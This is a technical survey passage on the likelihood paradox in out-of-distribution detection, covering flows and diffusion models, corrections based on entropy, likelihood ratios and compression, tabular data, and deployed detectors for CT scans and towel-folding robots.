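Flows such as Glow and the earlier RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer divides the image's coordinates into two halves, for example like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves one half alone and uses it to compute a shift t and a scale s for every coordinate x in the other half, which becomes

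(x + t) × eˢ

The logarithm of the layer's stretch factor is the sum of all the scales s, so larger scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify the output, which lowers its density under the Gaussian at the end of the flow. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only if x + t is close to zero, which means that −t must be a good prediction of x. If the prediction is typically off by 0.1, the layer can magnify the error tenfold and gain 3.3 bits for that coordinate. If it is typically off by 0.01, the layer can magnify the error a hundredfold and gain 6.6 bits.

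With a chessboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels are alike in almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a RealNVP model trained only on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit. A model trained on ImageNet did the same for a celebrity's face. The scales were especially large in black backgrounds and other patches of one colour. This also explains why simple foreign images, whose pixels are easier to predict, can get higher likelihood than the training images.

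If this account is right, making the neighbours less useful should reduce the reversal. Kirichenko and colleagues first had each layer of a network trained only on clothing predict one half of the image, top or bottom, from the other. On digits, the first layer did this badly, as expected, because such a network cannot infer the top of a digit from the bottom. But the second layer reconstructed its half almost perfectly, because the first layer had mixed information about the top half into the bottom half, where the second could use it.

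They therefore tried two changes that also obstruct this shortcut:

- A different sequence of masks made information pass through three layers before it could affect the part of the image it came from. The model of clothing then gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. For a model of faces, the gap narrowed but SVHN stayed slightly ahead.
- A bottleneck inside each layer's network forced the visible half through a small number of values. With 50 or 10 values, clothing had a much higher likelihood than digits. Faces again improved without overtaking SVHN.

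Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows have enough capacity to separate the datasets well by training them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. Ordinary training does not reward this separation. They also proved that a second distribution can always match a model's densities on every training image while giving any chosen set of foreign images an arbitrarily high density. Both distributions get the same training score, so the network's architecture largely determines the densities away from the training data.

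Another experiment trained flows on embeddings instead of pixels. Each embedding was a list of 1,792 numbers computed from an image by a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Flows trained on the embeddings of faces or house numbers (SVHN) detected the other datasets with AUROCs close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.73, so detection was still imperfect, but SVHN images no longer tended to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The embeddings have more than half as many coordinates as the images, so having fewer dimensions probably does not explain the whole improvement.

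The details about masks apply only to flows with coupling layers, but other types of model also give some foreign images higher likelihood. The broader point extends easily to autoregressive models, which work entirely by predicting each coordinate from earlier ones.

### Entropy plus divergence

The explanations so far concern particular images or networks. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give one that would apply even to a perfect density model. Let P be the distribution of normal data with density p, and Q the distribution of foreign data with density q. For any input x,

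log p(x) = log q(x) − log(q(x)/p(x))

Now average both sides over inputs from Q. The average of log q(x) is minus the entropy of Q, written H(Q). The average of log(q(x)/p(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P). Therefore

average log-likelihood of foreign data = −H(Q) − D(Q‖P)

For normal data under an exact model, the divergence is zero and the average is −H(P). Foreign data are thus more likely on average whenever

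H(Q) + D(Q‖P) < H(P)

The divergence measures how badly the model fits the foreign data, which is roughly what a detector should respond to. The entropy measures how varied the foreign data are, and it can outweigh the divergence. For the half-contrast static, the entropy is 2,230 nats and the divergence is 977, for a total of 3,207, which is less than the normal images' entropy of 4,359.

Log-likelihoods can vary a lot between images, so a higher average for foreign data doesn't mean that a foreign image will usually have a higher likelihood than a normal one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that, if foreign data have the higher average, a random foreign input has a higher likelihood than a random normal one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here μ is the difference between the two averages, and σ² is the sum of the two variances of log-likelihood. When μ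 is much larger than σ, the foreign input almost always has the higher likelihood.

The identity holds for any model and any two datasets with suitable densities, but it does not show how large either term is for real photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues give some limits. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for held-out house numbers, so their entropy is at most about that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.39 for house numbers, so SVHN's divergence from it must be at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fit house numbers poorly, but it still gave them high likelihood because their entropy is low.

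No similar calculation gives a lower limit for the entropy of CIFAR-10, so it is still unknown whether an exact model would also rank the two datasets the wrong way round. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that estimation error may be part of the reason trained models do so.

Entropy, unlike the divergence, depends on the coordinates, so "low entropy" here means low for a particular way of measuring volume.

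### Dividing by a background model

The identity suggests a remedy. If r is the density of some reference distribution R, the average of log(p(x)/r(x)) over foreign inputs is

D(Q‖R) − D(Q‖P)

The entropy of the foreign data cancels out in the ratio of the likelihood under the model of normal data to the likelihood under a reference model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think this may be why detectors that use such ratios have done well. These detectors treat a high ratio as normal, so they flag inputs that fit the reference model well compared with the model of normal data.

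*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit, dominate the likelihood. It proposes training a second model on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations damage the subject of an image but preserve much of the background's general character, so dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should remove most of the background's influence. Serrà and colleagues quote this method's AUROCs as 0.91 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.997 for digits against clothing. The method also improved detection in genetic sequences.

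Its drawback is that someone has to find out what the background of their data consists of and then model it, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) observes. Serrà and colleagues add that the two models must capture the background equally well. They avoid the second model by using a compressor. Since a file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the compressor can serve as a ready-made reference. With both terms in bits per dimension, the anomaly score is

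negative log-likelihood − compressed size

A simple foreign image has a low negative log-likelihood, but its compressed size is even lower, so the score can be high. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the image compressor.

| Images treated as anomalies | Likelihood alone | Corrected by compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 |
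| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The correction reverses the worst failures, but part of the 0.74 for CIFAR-100 in the last row may reflect overfitting. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the images used for training, which a model tends to fit slightly better than new ones. Held-out CIFAR-10 images are normal inputs, so their AUROC should be 0.5. With an autoregressive model, they scored 0.51, and CIFAR-100 scored only 0.54.

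The choice of compressor can also greatly affect how well the corrected score detects anomalies. When Glow was trained on clothing images and the anomalies were digits, the score had an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.84 with PNG and 0.49 with JPEG2000. All three compressors are lossless, and the density model was the same each time.

### How a bad background brings the coordinates back

A density ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, as long as the user converts both densities. Dauncey and colleagues point out that common ways of building the background model make the ratio depend on coordinates again. The 2019 method, for instance, replaces randomly chosen pixels with values drawn uniformly from the possible range, and whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale used for pixel values.

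Suppose one user records brightness as b, between 0 and 1, and another records the physical amount of light, which is roughly b². If both draw replacement pixel values uniformly on their own scales, the second user's values have a density of 2b on the first user's scale. The second user then draws dark pixels near b = 0.1 only a fifth as often as the first user, and bright pixels near b = 0.9 almost twice as often. As a result, the second user's background model will tend to give dark images a lower likelihood, and dividing by a lower likelihood makes these images look more normal. The two detectors can disagree even if both users have a perfect model of the normal data.

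If the recipe replaces every pixel, the background is uniform and the ratio reduces to Bishop's rule. Compressors have a similar weakness, because their designers tuned them to the scale on which image files store brightness.

A poor background can also worsen detection without any change of coordinates. Under an exact model, normal inputs have an average log-ratio of D(P‖R). Foreign inputs score higher on average if they are so unlike the background that D(Q‖R) exceeds D(P‖R) by more than D(Q‖P). Dividing by the background can then spoil a correct ranking. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports a possible example. With digits as normal data and clothing as anomalies, likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.98, but a likelihood ratio reached 0.09 and a complexity-based correction 0.34.

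### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon instead raised the entropy of the foreign data. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels, the AUROC rose from below 0.1 to nearly 1. Noise that a viewer would hardly notice thus removed the reversal. The result supports the entropy explanation, but it fits the neighbouring-pixel explanation just as well, since noise also makes pixels harder to predict.

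A real detector does not know in advance which images are foreign. Kim and Yoon therefore let the amount of noise depend on how familiar an image looks:

1. A network trained earlier on ImageNet converts all the normal training images into embeddings, which the detector stores.
2. For a new image, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity λ between its embedding and the stored ones. A value of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction.
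3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image.
4. The flow calculates the log-likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value counts as anomalous.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives 0.16. The table compares AUROCs for the flow ResFlow. In the "noise only" column, the flow was given noise of the appropriate strength (with 0.1 in place of 0.4) without the image.

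| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | celebrity faces | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clothing | digits | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
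| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method corrects every reversal in the table, but the last two columns suggest that the flow contributes little. It does little more than measure the amount of noise, which the similarity score has already determined. Kim and Yoon do not claim that the method outperforms the similarity score alone. They regard the noise-only result as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends mainly on entropy rather than on what an image shows.

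They also tested whether the flow adds anything when the similarity score is weaker. They used SVHN as normal data and drew random similarities that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. The full method reached between 0.78 and 0.82. But plain likelihood without noise reached at least 0.995 on the same pairs of datasets, so adding the noise did much more harm than good.

The row for clothing and digits also shows that the reversal varies between flows. Glow gave digits the higher likelihood, but ResFlow ranked most of them correctly.

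### Why tables of data rarely show the reversal

Much of the evidence above may not apply to the many anomaly detectors that work on tables of measurements or transactions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for comparing anomaly detectors. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal data and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors, some conventional and some neural, and averaged the results over ten runs.

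A low AUROC could simply mean that a dataset is difficult, so Kim and colleagues define the reversal by comparing the flow with other detectors. More than a set share of them must beat the flow, and every detector that beats it must do so by more than a set margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly meets this definition, since Glow's AUROC was about 0.06 and other methods exceeded 0.9. The tabular dataset *yeast* does not, although the flow's AUROC there was below 0.5. Seven of the 13 other detectors did better, but one by only 0.0002, and most of the 13 were also below 0.5.

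By this definition, the reversal was rare in tabular data. The flow also had the highest mean AUROC of all the detectors, at 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the runner-up. It ranked in the top two on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on only 6%, or about three datasets.

The definition is rather lenient towards the flow. Suppose the flow scores 0.10, twelve other detectors score 0.95 and the thirteenth scores 0.11. The smallest lead over the flow is only 0.01, which may be too small for the case to count as a reversal. Adding more detectors makes it more likely that one of them will score only slightly higher than the flow. However, the flow's good average results do not depend on this definition, and they would be hard to explain if reversals were common.

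Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of tabular data. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so small errors add up over fewer coordinates. The features are also less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. Strong correlations confine data to fewer dimensions, so they measure correlation by comparing the estimated number of dimensions the data occupy with the number of features. A customer's age is usually a poor predictor of the value in the next column, so a flow cannot gain much likelihood from a general rule that neighbours are alike.

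The ten image and text datasets in ADBench consist of embeddings instead of pixels or words. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.95 on embeddings of CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on embeddings of news articles, and outperformed six other neural detectors on both. On embeddings of film reviews, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, but the best of the six reached only 0.54.

Some tables resemble images in having many strongly correlated columns. Kim and colleagues give genomics data as an example and treat such tables as an exception to their conclusion.

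## Whether a better density model would remove the failures

The flows and diffusion models that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs of animals and vehicles were all imperfect, so their failures do not show what an exact model would do. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to estimation error in the models, not to the low-density rule. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact model would not guarantee anomaly detection. Who is right about this pair of datasets depends on whether a house number could ever come from the source that produced the photographs.

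### If photographs and house numbers never overlap

Zhang and colleagues would not expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If they are right, the two datasets' distributions have separate supports, and an exact model gives every house number a density of zero. The low-density rule would then catch all house numbers with no false alarms, whatever coordinates are used.

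They concede that nobody can test this assumption, so they also argue that rejecting it has an implausible consequence. If the two distributions overlap, no test can separate them perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the normal data, which they find hard to believe for such different pictures. This argument is weak if the overlap is tiny, though. If one photograph in 10¹⁰⁰ were a house number, a detector could flag every house number at a false alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is perfect in practice.

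### How small an error is enough

Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate house numbers despite giving them high density. Suppose there are a million normal images, all equally probable, and 100 foreign ones. An exact model gives each normal image a probability of one in a million. A slightly wrong model moves 1/10,000 of the total probability to the foreign images, so each of them also gets one in a million, slightly more than each normal image now has. The low-density rule then ranks every foreign image as more normal than every normal one. Yet the wrong model generates a foreign image only once in 10,000 samples, and its average negative log-likelihood on normal images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats.

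For real images, a far smaller error would be enough to cause the failure. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 1,014 more bits per image to encode house numbers than the one trained on house numbers. If we altered a perfect model of CIFAR-10 to draw from the house-number model with probability 2⁻¹⁰¹⁴ (about 10⁻³⁰⁵), it would give house numbers at least as high a likelihood as the trained CIFAR-10 model does. Nobody would ever see it generate a house number, and no measurement of its likelihood on held-out photographs could reveal the change.

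Maximum-likelihood training therefore does little to prevent such errors. It heavily penalizes a model that gives too little probability to the training images, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to other images. Kirichenko and colleagues prevented these errors in flows by also training them to lower the likelihood of the foreign images. Zhang and colleagues did the same with an autoregressive model of clothing images, using handwritten digits as the foreign images. The model's AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while its average log-likelihood on held-out clothing images fell by less than 1%, from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. This method requires examples of the anomalies, which most users lack.

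### Noise that makes the supports overlap

Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the supports overlap, because such noise can in principle turn any image into any other. House numbers would then have a density above zero. They add that, in general, nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support of the normal data, and that many people assume normal data can include anomalies.

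A density above zero can still be extremely low, however. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the photographs carry noise with standard deviation σ. If a house number differs from the nearest noise-free photograph by d in each of its 3,072 values, its exact log-density is lower than that of a typical noisy photograph by about

3,072 × d² / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.01 and d = 0.2, the gap is about 600,000 nats. The variety of the photographs could reduce this gap by only about 11,000 nats. Trained models err in the opposite direction by about 2,300 nats. The value of d is a guess, so the table shows how the result depends on it.

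| Difference per value | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 614,400 nats | 68,300 nats | 6,100 nats |
| 0.1 | 153,600 nats | 17,100 nats | 1,500 nats |
| 0.05 | 38,400 nats | 4,300 nats | 400 nats |

With noise of 0.01, the gap would shrink to 2,300 nats only if some photograph of an animal or vehicle differed from the image of the house number by at most 0.012 per value, or about three brightness levels. Slight noise therefore does not explain why house numbers get higher likelihood, and Zhang and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

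The supports could also overlap because the source of the photographs occasionally includes a house number. Suppose that a tiny share of normal images were house numbers distributed like those in SVHN, and that SVHN's entropy were just 0.1 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10's. Any share above about 10⁻⁹² would then make house numbers denser, on average, than the photographs. They would resemble the cold store's calibration readings, which were rare but tightly packed. An exact model's results would therefore depend on whether the chance of a stray house number is zero or just negligible, and no dataset could show which.

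For other anomalies, separate supports are implausible. A jammed instrument produces readings that a working one also produces, and a stolen card can be used to buy ordinary groceries. Le Lan and Dinh are therefore right that a perfect density model offers no general guarantee of anomaly detection, whether or not the supports are separate for house numbers.

### Images on a surface with fewer dimensions

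An exact density of photographs may not exist. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. A circle on a sheet of paper has a length but no area, so no finite density per unit of area can describe points spread along it. As a model concentrates its probability in a thinner and thinner ring around the circle, the likelihood it assigns to those points rises without limit. Defining an exact density would require measuring volume along the surface, which is another choice of base measure.

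Thin surfaces may also explain the reversed likelihoods. Suppose a model spreads its probability around surfaces that are 1 unit wide in some directions and 0.01 units thick in all others. Each direction in which a surface is thin instead of wide multiplies the density by 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the log-likelihood. Images on a surface with 500 fewer dimensions would therefore gain 2,300 nats, which is about the advantage that images of house numbers have.

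*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea using the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the surface. In its example, nearly all of a model's samples lie on a thin, flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and a small share δ lie on a thin thread far away. Both are ε thick and extend over a distance of about σ. The thread is denser than the sheet if ε is less than about δσ. With δ = 1%, σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet but supplies only one sample in a hundred. If the sheet had many more dimensions than the thread, the thread could still be denser even if its share of samples were far too small for anyone to notice.

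The local dimension also determines how quickly the probability inside a ball around a point grows with the ball's radius. If the ball is small but wider than the surface is thick, doubling the radius multiplies the probability inside by about 2 to the power of the local dimension. An input with a low local dimension can therefore have a high density but very little probability around it.

Kamkari and colleagues used this to build a detector that flags an input if either its likelihood or its estimated local dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent changes to the latent vector that noticeably alter the image. For a diffusion model, they estimate it from the directions in which the model moves slightly noisy copies of the image back towards the surface. They calibrate both estimates using only training images. The table gives AUROCs.

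| Normal data | Anomalies | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| Clothing | digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Clothing | letters and digits | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10 | celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

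These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because for each false alarm rate they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most anomalies, and a user without examples of anomalies could not choose that pair. Choosing thresholds this way also means that adding the dimension can never lower the AUROC. Even so, a rise from 0.06 to 0.94 is hard to explain unless house numbers have a lower local dimension under these models. The smaller gains on faces and letters suggest that dimension is only part of the explanation.

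### Testing a model on its own samples

Kamkari and colleagues agree that photographs and house numbers probably do not overlap, but they reject the view that a poor fit causes the failures. They tested this view by using images generated by each model as the normal data. The model's density for these images is exact by definition, apart from numerical error in computing a diffusion model's likelihoods. When the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and the anomalies were house numbers, the AUROC was 0.014 for the flow and 0.000 for the diffusion model, even worse than with real photographs. Numerical error is an unlikely cause, since computing the diffusion model's likelihoods more precisely did not remove the reversal on real images.

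This comes close to testing a perfect density model in practice. The density is correct and the anomalies are real pictures that nobody designed to fool a detector, yet the low-density rule almost always ranks them as less anomalous than the normal data.

However, it does not refute Zhang and colleagues. A model that mistakenly gives images of house numbers a high density defines a distribution in which they have a tiny probability. Knowing that distribution exactly is not the same as knowing the distribution of photographs exactly. The two explanations are also similar, since in both, models give foreign images high density but negligible total probability. They differ mainly in whether such a small error counts as a poor fit.

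The result also varies between models. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, with a Glow model and celebrity faces, the exact density reached an AUROC of 0.96, while Kamkari and colleagues' flow reached only 0.24 on faces.

### Exact denoisers

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, found a similar problem in detectors that use a diffusion model's reconstruction error instead of its likelihood. Such a detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and flags the image if the result differs too much from the original. They prove that, for an exact denoiser,

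average error on foreign images − average error on normal images = difference in difficulty + mismatch

The difficulty of a dataset is the average error of the best possible denoiser for it. The mismatch is the extra error from using the denoiser for normal images on foreign ones, and it is never negative. If foreign images are easy enough to denoise, the difference in difficulty outweighs the mismatch, and they look more normal than the normal images. The average log-likelihood combines entropy and divergence in much the same way.

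Half-contrast static is a simple example. Suppose the detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. The exact denoiser for full-contrast static divides the noisy image by two. Its average squared error per coordinate is 0.50 on normal images but only 0.31 on the half-contrast anomalies.

Javid and colleagues estimated both terms for house numbers, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as normal data and trained denoisers in place of exact ones. The mismatch cancelled only 18% to 51% of the advantage house numbers had from being easier to denoise. If these estimates are roughly right, a better denoiser would not fix the detector.

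Javid and colleagues also tested likelihood from diffusion models on 12 pairs from four datasets of small photographs, and its AUROC averaged 0.584. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it was 0.545, far above the 0.064 that Kamkari and colleagues found, so the size of the failure seems to depend heavily on the model or on how its likelihood is computed. Javid and colleagues' detector combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. It averaged 0.897, which suggests that diffusion models contain much useful information that their likelihood does not capture.

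### Models that fit worse and detect better

A better fit to the normal data does not always improve detection, though one might expect it to if estimation error causes the failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a simple counterexample. Normal data follow a standard Gaussian, anomalies follow a Gaussian of the same width centred on 2, and the model is a Gaussian of that width centred on μ. The table shows how μ affects the fit and the AUROC of the low-density rule.

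| Centre of the model, μ | Average log-likelihood lost on normal data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| far below 0 | unlimited | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.919 |
| 0 (exact) | none | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 nats | 0.145 |

Detection is best when the model is moved infinitely far to the left, which makes its fit infinitely bad. Density then falls steadily from left to right across the data, so the rule flags high readings, as the Neyman–Pearson test would. The models centred on −1 and 1 fit the normal data equally badly, but the one centred on −1 detects anomalies better than the exact model, while the one centred on 1 does no better than guessing. Fit alone therefore does not show how well a model will detect anomalies, and a user would need to know that the anomalies lie to the right to choose the helpful error.

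Zhang and colleagues give a general version of this result. If p, the density of normal data, and q, the density of anomalies, have overlapping supports, a model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) makes the low-density rule the best possible test. Such a model usually describes the normal data wrongly. An accidental error can help too. In their test on celebrity faces, they treated the Glow model as the true source of normal images and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact density.

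The 2025 paper also describes three experiments with trained models:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** A mixture with one Gaussian per ImageNet category modelled the features that ResNet-50, an image classifier, computes from photographs. Replacing the estimated covariances step by step with an identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, steadily worsened the fit. Yet detection of photographs from categories outside the training set steadily improved. These anomalies presumably stand out in directions where normal features also vary a lot, which the better-fitting model discounts.
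- **Flows of different sizes.** Among RealNVP models of celebrity faces, those with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Detection got better as the fit improved, but eventually got worse again.
- **A diffusion transformer.** This much larger model generates images of 256 by 256 pixels and learned from ImageNet. Its training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, was a decent score for detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but it failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

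Developers therefore cannot assume that improving a model's likelihood will improve detection. The failures also occur in the diffusion transformer, so they are probably not limited to small models or small images, although results from a single model cannot show how they change with scale.

These results don't show what an exact model of photographs would do. The Gaussian mixtures are crude approximations at any setting, and the trend among imperfect flows may not continue up to a perfect one. If the supports are separate, an exact model would detect anomalies perfectly, even if detection got worse as models approached it. But reaching that point would require removing errors as small as 10⁻³⁰⁵ of the total probability, and held-out likelihood cannot show whether a model has removed them.

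## Likelihood alarms in medical, robotic and other deployed systems

In deployed systems, an alarm from a trained density model or a related score means that an input is unusual in the detector's representation, such as pixels, a network's embeddings or a list of particle energies. Operators usually want to know something different, such as whether a machine is faulty or whether the next model to process the input will make a mistake.

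How unusual an input is does not determine whether it is harmful. A robot trained to fold flat towels may fold a crumpled one successfully and drop a flat one. A likelihood alarm would correctly flag the crumpled towel, though there is no reason to stop the robot, and would not flag the flat towel that the robot drops.

### A million inputs a day

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalous, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. Each day the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes a minute to check, checking them all takes 168 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

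The detection rate holds only for the kind of anomaly on which someone measured it. If a different kind appears, the detection rate can fall while the false alarm rate stays the same:

| Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 20 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 1% (same as flagging at random) | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 0% | 0 | 9,999 | 0% |

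The total number of alarms would not reveal the change, because false alarms vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 100, and losing all 80 correct alarms would look like ordinary variation. Staff who checked every alarm would confirm fewer anomalies, but that could also mean fewer had occurred.

A stricter threshold reduces the workload but misses more anomalies. For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 80%, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.008%. But if the scores of normal inputs and anomalies follow Gaussians of equal width, a threshold that strict lowers the detection rate to 27%. The detector would then raise 27 correct alarms and 80 false ones.

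The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that an input is safe. At a detection rate of 80%, an input that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being anomalous, compared with 1 in 10,000 for inputs in general. At 20%, the chance is still about 1 in 12,000. The downstream model also makes mistakes on normal inputs. If it is wrong on 2% of them, regardless of their anomaly score, it makes about 19,800 mistakes a day on normal inputs that raise no alarm. The 20 anomalies missed each day at the 80% detection rate add at most 20 mistakes to that total.

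### CT scans that a liver model may get wrong

A liver segmentation model outlines the liver on a computed tomography (CT) scan, for example to help doctors check whether a procedure has destroyed enough tissue around a tumour. One such model did well on most scans but failed on some that showed metal stents or ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen), neither of which had appeared in its training data.

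Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, tried to detect features of this kind, using needles as the example of metal. They trained StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images, on 136,908 cross-sections of abdominal scans. For each new cross-section, they search for the closest image that StyleGAN2 can generate and use the remaining difference as the anomaly score, which is a reconstruction error rather than a likelihood. The method assumes that the network cannot generate features absent from its training images, so a needle or a pool of fluid should leave a large difference.

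The table gives AUROCs for the better of the two difference measures, which compares how often each brightness value occurs in the two images, regardless of position.

| Anomalous cross-sections | Scored on the whole image | Scored inside the body only |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Head and neck | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Lungs | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Female pelvis | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Needles | 0.69 | 0.69 |
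| Ascites | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Woodland and colleagues report the mean of the last column, 0.86, as their main result for failure detection. Scans of the wrong part of the body raise this mean the most, and a hospital could usually recognise those from the scan's records. The mean for needles and ascites, the features linked to real failures, is only 0.68. If scores followed Gaussians of equal width, an AUROC of 0.69 would correspond to a detection rate of about 5% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

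The way the scans were represented strongly affected the results. Leaving out the area around the body raised the AUROC for head and neck scans from worse than chance to nearly perfect, probably because those scans contain more empty background, which is easy to reproduce. The brightness setting may also have made needles harder to detect. Woodland and colleagues used the standard setting for viewing livers, which shows everything above a certain density as pure white, so metal and dense bone can look equally bright.

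The best score also depended on the data. In a second experiment on chest X-rays, the average squared difference between pixels detected edge-filtered images with an AUROC of 0.98, while the measure that had worked better on CT scans reached only 0.57. A user without examples of anomalies could not have known which score to choose. All-black images went undetected because StyleGAN2 could reproduce them. Density models similarly give high likelihood to images of a single colour.

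An alarm is easier to check if the detector also shows where the problem is. When Woodland and colleagues divided each CT image into 16 patches, the patch with the largest error contained the needle, or image distortion it had caused, in 70% of cases and the ascites in 93%. But they did not run the liver model on these scans, so the results do not show how often an alarm would have coincided with a bad outline. They consider the current version unsuitable for clinical use.

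### Robots that fold towels

Robots can learn a task by imitating human demonstrations. The resulting program, called a policy, chooses actions from camera images and the robot's joint positions. It can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. It assumes that failures produce observations unlike those in successful runs.

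Xu and colleagues' most successful score uses a flow model. A network turns the camera images into embeddings, and the flow maps these, together with the robot's joint positions, to a latent vector that should follow a standard Gaussian. The anomaly score is the squared length of that vector. It omits the flow's stretch factor, which is hard to estimate when inputs have many coordinates. The score is therefore open to Le Lan and Dinh's objection that a perfect flow could place any given input near the centre of the Gaussian. In practice, it came first more often than any of the eight other scores they tried, including the flow's full log-likelihood.

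Xu and colleagues vary the alarm threshold over the course of a run, setting it so that at most 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. They tested the detector on four simulated tasks and on real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes accepted, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures use the best-performing score for each task, which a user could not identify without examples of failure. The scores also sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

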